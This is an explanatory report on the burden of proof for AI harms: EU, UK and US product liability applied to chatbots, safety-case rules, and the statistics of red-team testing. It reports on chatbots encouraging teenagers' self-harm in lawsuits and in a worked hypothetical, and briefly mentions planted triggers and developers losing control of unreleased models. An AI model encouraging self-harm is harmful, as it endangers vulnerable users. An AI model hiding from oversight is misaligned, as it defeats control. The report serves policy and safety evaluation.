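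Courts have disagreed about whether the defence covers a known risk that cannot be detected in the individual product. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood was infected, but for part of the period it had no test to identify the infected bags. The English High Court rejected the defence because the risk was known. Two years earlier, an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV that the available tests could not detect.

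This disagreement matters for language models because a developer may know that chatbots sometimes encourage self-harm without being able to find the particular conversations in which its own chatbot will do so. The defence fails under the English reasoning, but the developer could use the Dutch decision to argue for it. Because dangerous advice from chatbots is now well documented, the defence is probably most useful for kinds of behaviour that nobody had described. Even a hidden tendency with a secret trigger may not qualify, since researchers have published work on planted triggers for years.

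The new directive also extends the relevant period to cover knowledge available when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". For a hosted chatbot, that appears to include research published after launch. A developer relying on the defence would need to follow the research for as long as it runs the model.

### A worked example

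In a hypothetical case, a 16-year-old boy uses a companion chatbot that a company runs on its own servers and markets to teenagers. Over three weeks he often tells it that he wants to hurt himself. It usually gives him a helpline number, but twice it replies approvingly. He injures himself and survives, and his parents sue on his behalf in a country that has put the directive into law.

The parents have screenshots of the two replies, their son's medical records and proof that the company knew his age. This evidence should make their claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure, so they ask for the full conversations, the company's self-harm tests and its reports of similar incidents.

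| Provision | What the parents show | What the company must then disprove |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The company withheld evidence it had to disclose | The defect |
| 10(2)(b) | The chatbot broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent such harm | The defect |
| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the injury | The defect |
| 10(3) | The chatbot was defective, and such a defect typically leads to this kind of injury | The causal link |
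| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult, and the defect or the causal link is likely | Whichever of the two the court presumed |

Suppose the company discloses everything and broke no safety rule. The parents might then call the two replies an obvious malfunction. The company would answer that an exploding bottle has clearly malfunctioned, but people can interpret a reply in a long conversation in several ways. If the judge agreed with the company, the parents would turn to Article 10(4) and argue that they cannot explain why the network produced those replies, and that two approving replies to a teenager in distress make a defect likely.

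If the judge presumes a defect, the company has to show that the chatbot was as safe as the public could expect. It may produce tests in which the model encouraged self-harm in one of 100,000 simulated conversations with distressed users. Such tests are evidence of a low failure rate, which helps if the court accepts that some failures are unavoidable, but they do not contradict the screenshots. The company needs evidence about these particular conversations, such as its logs, to dispute that the chatbot wrote those replies. It could also concede the replies and argue that the boy made the model produce them in a way nobody could foresee. That would be hard to maintain if he had only told a chatbot for teenagers how he felt.

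To disprove the causal link, a developer would have to show that the boy would have injured himself even without the replies. Tests of the model provide little evidence about this. Suppose a study found that 3 in 1,000 distressed teenagers injured themselves in a month without encouragement from a chatbot, and that 5 in 1,000 did so after receiving it. If the teenagers were otherwise alike, the encouragement would account for two of every five injuries among those who received it. With no other evidence, there would be a 40% chance that the replies caused this boy's injury.

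The company could show a 60% chance that the replies made no difference, so a court that decides on what is more probable would find against the parents with or without a presumption of causation. But if causation is presumed and the court requires the company to rebut it to a high degree of probability, the company would lose on the same figures. The directive leaves the standard for rebuttal open.

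The development risk defence would probably fail because the danger was widely known. The company's terms of use could not exclude its liability (Article 15), although a court may reduce the damages if the injured person was also at fault (Article 13).

### National laws and the dispute over opaque systems

EU member states must write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker, found in late June that only Hungary had finished. Thirteen countries, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, were at earlier stages, and another 13, including France, Spain and Poland, had taken no significant public step. The survey placed Cyprus in the last group, but Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, counted it among the countries with a published bill. If a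 country misses the deadline, claimants there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

National versions of the directive already differ on the points that matter most here. The Finnish draft omits the development risk defence, as the directive allows, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Sweden and Finland have dropped "excessive" from the condition about difficulties of proof, which may make the presumption in Article 10(4) easier to obtain. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for liability rules after recent incidents with AI agents.

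Faegre Drinker reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, considers the standards for the presumptions vague and wants the Commission to issue guidance. A deeper objection is that a developer could have to pay for harm from a product that was not defective. European product liability was already strict, in that claimants did not have to prove fault, but they did have to prove a defect. If the complexity of a neural network satisfies one condition of Article 10(4) and a modest showing of likelihood satisfies the other, a developer could lose because nobody, including its own engineers, can fully explain the network. The rule could even favour a simple program that injures more people, since claimants can inspect the program and would get no presumption.

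Supporters can point out that the directive's stated aim is to help claimants "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". The claimant still has to prove the damage and show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the developer can contest every element. Someone also has to bear the loss when neither side can explain what happened. The developer chose to sell a system it does not fully understand and, unlike an injured user, can pay for better tests and records. Fault-based law may leave these losses with the victims. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties.

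Whether the critics are right depends mostly on how courts interpret "likely" and what they accept as rebuttal. If "likely" means more probable than not, and good test evidence can rebut the presumption, developers will mainly lose cases where the evidence already points against them. If a weak suspicion is enough, and developers must prove the opposite with near certainty, the result comes close to liability for any injury that an opaque system might have caused. The text permits both readings, so the complaint about vagueness is fair, but courts won't necessarily choose the harsher reading.

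### The UK proposal to share the risk

The United Kingdom still applies its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old EU directive, and it is unclear how far the Act covers software. Northern Ireland has to implement the new directive under its post-Brexit arrangements. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on reform on October 8, 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the project's terms of reference had already described the regime as "no longer fit for purpose" and raised the question of whether the claimant's burden is "too onerous".

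The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposals would extend the Act to software and AI systems, including those supplied online. In cases of "exceptional evidential difficulties", they would create a rebuttable presumption of defect and a mechanism for sharing the risk. According to secondary reports, a defendant could accept the presumption and pay part of the damages. The proposals would keep the existing defences and update them for digital products, so a developer could still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect.

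If the reports are right, the choice would depend on how good the developer's evidence is. Suppose a claim is worth £1 million and the reduced share is half, a figure invented for this example. A developer with a 70% chance of rebutting the presumption would pay £300,000 on average if it fought, plus legal costs, compared with £500,000 if it accepted. A developer with a 30% chance would pay £700,000 on average if it fought, so it would do better to accept.

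This would soften the all-or-nothing rule that Lord Hoffmann described in *In re B*. Some people injured by a truly defective product would recover only part of their loss, and some makers of safe products would pay for harm they did not cause. The proposals are provisional. The consultation closes on January 14, 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year.

### Design defects in US law

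Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. A complaint about how a chatbot behaves will usually allege a design defect, meaning that every copy is unsafe because of choices the developer made. States use different tests for design defects, and they do not all place the burden of proof on the same side.

Courts in many states weigh a design's risks against its benefits, often by asking whether a safer alternative existed. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted this approach in its 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The claimant generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a filter that ends conversations about self-harm or an earlier version of the model that handled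 them better. The claimant has to identify the alternative, as with less discriminatory alternatives under Title VII.

California reverses part of that burden. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), falling lumber injured a construction worker who had jumped from a high-lift loader when its load began to shift. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising supports and other safety features. The California Supreme Court held that a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court explicitly shifted the burden of persuasion, reasoning that the maker has most of the evidence about design choices.

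Under *Barker*, a developer can admit that its chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm and still win if the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The outcome then depends largely on what counts as the design. If it is the whole chatbot, the developer can count everything useful the product does for millions of people. If it is one feature, such as a tendency to agree with the user, the benefits are smaller and a safer alternative is easier to imagine. The jury also considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost, so the developer would be wise to keep a record of the alternatives it tried.

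Claimants may find it easier to argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California court limited this consumer expectations test to cases in which everyday experience tells people how safely a product should perform. A jury may well have a view on whether a chatbot should encourage a child to hurt himself, even if it might not know how a car's wheel assembly should behave in a particular collision, the issue in *Soule*. Under this test the claimant keeps the burden of proof, and the developer cannot defeat the claim with evidence of the product's benefits.

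### The chatbot lawsuits and products that behave

The early lawsuits over chatbots have not yet resolved how these tests apply. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked for months with characters on the company's app, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of her claims go forward. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

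*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, concerns a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' claims include defective design, which makes the rule in *Barker* relevant. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death, blamed misuse of the product and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those messages may help OpenAI on causation and on the overall safety of the design, but they do not disprove the claim that other messages in the same conversations did harm.

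Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. One state classified an online gambling app as a product and another did not, according to the abstract of an article by Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). In Duffourc's view, a problem would remain even if every court accepted software as a product, because courts test for defects by looking for a static condition, and AI products exhibit "behavior". Negligence law has standards for the behaviour of people and companies, but courts cannot apply them to a product.

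Comparing the loader in *Barker* with a chatbot illustrates Duffourc's point. An engineer could inspect the loader after the accident and see that it lacked stabilising supports. But an engineer who repeats a dead boy's last message to a chatbot may get a harmless reply, because the software chooses its words partly at random or because the company has since updated the model. The claimant then has no fixed flaw to point to, and the developer cannot use the harmless reply to prove that no flaw existed.

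The two kinds of product differ less than they first appear to. Each version of a model is a fixed set of numbers, and the probabilities of its replies under fixed conditions are properties of that version, much as a bottle's chance of exploding is a property of its glass. Under *Barker*, courts already weigh risks, which are probabilities. Duffourc's objection is stronger for systems that keep learning, or that developers change every few weeks, because the version that caused the harm may no longer exist.

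Duffourc proposes a new category of "risk management defects" for products that behave. If courts adopted it, they would presumably look less at the single bad reply and more at what the developer did to find and limit such replies. The developer would then have to disprove a failure in its precautions, and it can document those far more easily than it can prove that a model does not do something. Claimants might find that this moves product liability back towards negligence, where a careful developer can win even though its product injured someone.

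## What safety-case rules ask developers to show before release

Product liability courts hear a claim after someone has been hurt. Safety rules in some dangerous industries require an operator to convince a regulator that its plant is safe enough before running it. Laws, codes and company policies now apply parts of this approach to the most capable AI models. Before release there is no incident to dispute, so the developer has to make a claim about the future, usually that a disaster is sufficiently unlikely or that the model is not capable of causing one.

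### Origins in nuclear power and offshore oil

Regulators once relied mainly on detailed design rules. An inspector could check that a pipe had the required thickness, but a plant could satisfy every rule and still be dangerous in a way the rules did not anticipate. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Britain began licensing nuclear sites, and operators had to justify the safety of their own plants. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the wider change to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics argued that design rules did not make companies examine their systems thoroughly.

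The best-known of these accidents happened in the North Sea on July 6, 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and killed 167 people. Workers had started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case, even if nobody has shown that the installation is dangerous.

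### The four parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch one for an AI model that anybody can use online:

- The *objective* is the standard the system has to meet. In the sketch, the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year.
- The *argument* explains why the system meets the objective. Here it is that the model lacks the capabilities that such an event would require.
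- The *evidence* supports the argument, for example with capability tests and reports from outside testers.
- The *scope* states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, after which the developer must prepare a new safety case.

Nobody can measure a risk of one in ten million per year by running a model and counting disasters. The argument in the sketch is therefore that the model lacks the capabilities a disaster would require, rather than that disasters are rare enough. Testers can at least try to disprove that claim, but the argument only works if experts have correctly identified those capabilities.

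A reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, so the developer carries the burden of persuasion. The safety case has to explain why the developer's test results make the risk acceptable, and it is incomplete if it only lists the tests. By contrast, the police in *Bridges* could have met their duty by taking reasonable steps to check for bias.

This method suits AI models less well than oil platforms. An engineer who designs a platform specifies what each part should do, then looks for ways it could fail. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover a model's capabilities only after training it. When a company builds on another company's model, the supplier may also change that model without notice, leaving the company with a safety case for a model that is no longer running.

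### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law usually requires an operator to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The phrase goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the side of a mine roadway had collapsed and killed a miner. The Court of Appeal said that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer has to prove that they are. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 keeps this burden of proof on the employer, even in criminal cases.

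This is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a safeguard costs £5 million a year and prevents one death a year, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. An ordinary comparison would reject the safeguard. But if the regulator treats costs as grossly disproportionate only when they exceed three times the benefit, the operator has to install it, because £5 million is below the £6 million threshold.

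The operator must again prove a negative, that no further reasonable precaution was available. Like the employer in *Hardys & Hansons*, it can do this with a record of the options it considered and why it rejected them. An AI developer could keep such a record, but it would struggle to calculate the benefit of its precautions, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how many deaths a filter for dangerous biology questions prevents.

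### The Nimrod Review

A safety case can also be worthless. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod that should have identified this danger but did not.

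Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the accident for the government, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise that left many hazards unresolved, and neither the customer nor the independent adviser stopped it. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming such documents "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers instead of collecting support for a conclusion they already held.

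The physicist Richard Feynman criticised similar reasoning after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals on earlier flights, all of which landed safely. *Affirmative safety* (2024) quotes Feynman's warning that those successes did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless somebody fully understood the erosion. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it treats a year without a disaster as proof that its model cannot cause one.

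Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

### The European code of practice

No law in force requires a full safety case for an AI model. The EU comes closest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm from weapons or from loss of control over a model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed.

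Signatories set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and decide whether a model meets them before releasing it. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report with a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including any safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These requirements cover all four parts of a safety case, but the main difference is that the developer sets its own objective.

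The code also puts the burden of proof on developers that want to do less than it normally requires. Signatories will often need state-of-the-art measures unless they can show by a simpler method that systemic risk is "conclusively ruled out". They must also bring in independent evaluators. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions, one for a developer that demonstrates that its model is "similarly safe" to a model that already complies, and one for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

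Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and order corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission would ordinarily have to prove a breach before imposing a fine, but it is easier to prove that a developer's risk assessment was inadequate than that its model is dangerous.

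### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Its less strict successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents. They may not make materially false statements about these risks.

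The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation but has to prove that the violation occurred. A developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it has complied, however risky its model is.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53. The amended act drops that ban and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

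Both laws count deaths, injuries or property damage towards a catastrophic risk only if they come from a single incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred separate suicides, those deaths would therefore fall outside the definition, and the families would have to rely on product liability law.

### Company frameworks and the precautionary default

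The frameworks that these laws refer to began as voluntary policies. A typical one names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company will add once a model has it. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case has to justify the thresholds in the developer's framework as well as show that the model complies with it. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case review before external release once a model reaches certain capability levels.

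Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Under a precautionary default, the company then treats the model as having reached it and adds the safeguards that threshold requires.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having determined that the model required them. Its policy called for these protections on any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but said it could no longer clearly do so for Opus 4. It therefore added classifiers that block dangerous conversations about such weapons and strengthened security against theft of the model. In July 2025 OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although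 it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The default makes the developer bear the consequences of an inconclusive test. If testers had been required to prove that Opus 4 was dangerous, Anthropic could have released it without the extra protections. Under the default, Anthropic could still release the model, but the protections cost it some money and wrongly blocked some conversations. Developers can accept this much more easily than a rule that forbids release until they have excluded the danger.

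Once a company stops claiming that its model is incapable of helping a weapon-maker, it needs evidence that its safeguards will stop nearly everyone who tries to get that help. This is a claim about how often the safeguards fail, and skilled attackers will look for the failures.

The company still decides what counts as ruling a capability out, and it can rewrite its policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to hold back a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place beforehand, arguing in part that it would achieve little by stopping while competitors carried on. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework but would allow such a change if the developer published the new version and its reasons.

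### The proposals in Congress

Three federal bills would go further, though none was law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills place the burden quite differently.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer that failed to convince the regulator would presumably have to wait, as an oil company does. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

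The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Republican sponsor Celeste Maloy said developers should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the other measures would start after 18 months.

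The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the least prescriptive. Under the July 2026 version, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, the largest developers would hire licensed assessors to judge whether their precautions are adequate. It defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a lower standard than "as low as reasonably practicable", because a very useful model could pass even if its developer had left out a cheap safeguard that would have halved the risk. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

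Under that version, the government could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer challenged the suspension, the Commerce Secretary would bear the burden of justifying it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Anthropic has drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, expects the bill's effect to depend on details such as the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". If the government had to prove the risk, it would have difficulty blocking a model about which little was known.

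| Rule or proposal | What the developer has to show | If the evidence on danger is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| UK offshore safety case | Major risks are as low as reasonably practicable | The installation may not operate |
| EU code of practice | Risks are acceptable under criteria the developer has set | The developer should add safeguards or hold the model back |
| California's SB 53 | It has published its framework and assessments and follows the framework | Release can go ahead |
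| MONITOR Act | Enough to obtain approval | Release would probably have to wait |
| SAFE AI Act | The model meets government standards | It depends on how the regulator writes the standards |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, in an assessor's judgement | The model stays available unless the government can justify an order |

### Who should bear the burden

Supporters of putting the burden of proof on developers often cite drug approval. In the United States, a company has to submit evidence that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the regulator can refuse approval because the evidence is too thin, without proving that the drug is harmful. Supporters also argue that developers know their models best and can run tests that outsiders cannot, much the same reason the California court gave in *Barker* for making manufacturers justify their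 designs. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for mandatory independent audits and government standards.

The size of the possible harm is another reason. Suppose delaying a model's release costs society $1 billion, and the model might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. Delay is worthwhile whenever it prevents more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of the disaster. A rule that made the government prove danger on the balance of probabilities would allow the release even if the chance of disaster were 40%. Compensation afterwards is a poor substitute, because no company could pay for a disaster on that scale.

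Critics reply that a literal demand for proof of safety would ban AI development, because there is no accepted proof of safety for a general-purpose model and nobody knows what one would look like. They also point out that people die when a drug regulator delays a good medicine. The public blames the regulator more for approving a bad one, so the regulator may become too cautious. An AI regulator could make the same error, and strict rules might hold back careful developers while careless ones elsewhere continued.

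*Affirmative safety* argues for putting the burden on developers, but it does not demand literal proof. It would have regulators set a threshold for each type of risk and require developers to present evidence that they stay below it. This follows the example of nuclear power, where the designer of a reactor has to show that serious damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years. For AI-enabled biological weapons, the paper suggests a threshold of 1 in 100,000 as an illustration. It does not say whether that is per year or over a model's lifetime, which greatly affects what a developer has to show.

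This answers the objection to literal proof by limiting the negative that a developer must prove. A nuclear engineer can calculate the risk of core damage from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but an AI developer has no comparable figures for the parts of a neural network. A threshold that no available evidence could meet would still amount to a ban. Regulators could avoid that by letting a developer narrow the claim, for example by releasing a model only to vetted users or only with certain safeguards, and widening access as the evidence improves.

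## Test runs without a failure

The most common evidence of safety is a test run in which the model never misbehaved. A developer sends the model thousands of prompts, and a grader (a person or another model) finds no harmful replies. Such a run cannot show that the failure rate is zero, but it limits how high the rate can plausibly be. Statisticians can calculate this limit exactly under certain conditions, but tests of language models often don't meet them.

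### The highest rate that a clean run leaves open

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, and each test prompt is an independent random draw from the prompts it will get in real use. The chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%:

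(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 3,000 prompts without a failure, the bound is 0.1%, so the developer cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, a billion requests a day would produce a million failures.

The 95% means that a model with a true failure rate above 0.1% would fail at least once in at least 95% of such runs. This is not the probability that the true rate is below 0.1%, which still depends on the prior even after a clean run.

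If a model fails each test independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* tests find at least one failure, called their detection power, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how often an unsafe model would pass tests of various sizes. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets in Kaur's comparison has 2,100.

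| True failure rate | Passes 520 prompts | Passes 2,100 | Passes 10,000 | Passes 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | about 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that existing test sets provide good evidence about common failures but are far from adequate for rare ones. A model that fails once in 100 requests would almost certainly fail at least once on AdvBench, but one that fails once in 10,000 would get through it without a failure 95% of the time.

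The calculation also depends on the developer reporting its first run. If the developer finds a failure, retrains the model on that prompt and repeats the test, the second run will probably show no failures even if similar prompts still cause them. Reporting the failure would have weakened the result only slightly, since one failure in 3,000 raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

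### What weakens the bound

Developers tend to write test prompts by varying the details of a limited number of templates, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others. The usual correction for this similarity divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. Suppose the 3,000 prompts came from 100 templates with 30 versions each, and the correlation is 0.5. The design effect is then 15.5, so the run is equivalent to about 194 independent prompts, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%.

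That figure is approximate. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates. With the same inputs, it gives a bound of about 0.75%. If all the versions of a template passed or failed together, the run would amount to only 100 tests and the bound would be 3%. The right bound depends on how strongly failures are correlated within a template. The developer has to estimate that correlation from other tests, because a run without failures provides no data on it.

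Independence is also hard to defend when a test samples several answers to the same prompt. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt but counted prompts rather than answers. Readers therefore cannot work out how often an individual answer was harmful, which is the rate that matters to users. Independence is even harder to defend for AI agents, since 200 safe actions in one session are not 200 independent tests. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes agents from its method because earlier tasks affect later ones through memory and tools.

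Graders also miss failures. If a grader catches 60% of them, the 3,000 clean prompts show only that failures it would catch occur less than 0.1% of the time. The true failure rate could be as high as 0.1% divided by 0.6, or about 0.17%. Adding the template correction would raise the bound to about 2.6%. Dividing by 0.6 works only if the grader is equally likely to miss any failure. If it never recognises harmful advice in Welsh, a clean run sets no limit on how often the model gives such advice.

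The most serious problem is that real users may send different prompts from those the testers used. Kaur gives an extreme case in which the model fails only on one kind of prompt, which makes up almost none of the test and almost all of real use. The test would probably find no failures, and the model would fail nearly every time after release. A test without failures therefore does not establish an upper limit on the failure rate in use unless the developer can also show that the test prompts represent real ones.

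Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By a standard measure of similarity in wording, the test prompts were about three times as close to each other as to the real queries. This is unsurprising for collections of harmful requests, and the test prompts may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

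A court or regulator may not have the numbers it needs to calculate a bound. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to correct for similar prompts.

### Older limits on proof by testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. They commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that an aircraft meets this target would take three billion test hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

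In the early 1990s, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether any statistical method could avoid such enormous tests for software that lives depend on. They concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that none could. They rejected models that predict reliability from how quickly programmers find and fix bugs. They also doubted the practice of running several separately written programs side by side, because the reliability calculation depends on the programs failing independently.

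Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise argued that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". In 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini wrote that software that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same period again without failing. This rule follows from treating all failure rates as equally likely before testing. After *n* clean tests, the chance that the next *n* are also clean is then (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), just over one half. A model that has passed 3,000 prompts therefore has roughly a 50% chance of passing all of another 3,000.

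Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

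Testing is easier for developers of language models, because they can run many copies of a model at once and can afford a few million test conversations. But every new version of the model starts with no test record, so a developer that relies on tests of the old version has to argue that the new one is no worse.

### Finding rare failures with fewer tests

In random testing, most runs use prompts that the model handles well. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around ten million runs, although about 300,000 runs without a failure would be enough to put an upper bound of one in 100,000 on the rate. They also found that three models' failures on simple maths problems clustered around certain inputs. On one type of problem, 82% of an OpenAI model's errors came when a fraction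 in the question was 2/7. By testing such inputs more often and correcting the estimate for that, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs. Harmful behaviour may not cluster as neatly as arithmetic mistakes.

The correction is called importance sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied it to a model's possible replies to a single question. They first showed why one reply per question is not enough by putting 313 harmful questions to five small open models, once with each model always choosing the most likely token and then 10,000 times with tokens sampled at random.

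| Model | Questions with a harmful reply, one try | Questions with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

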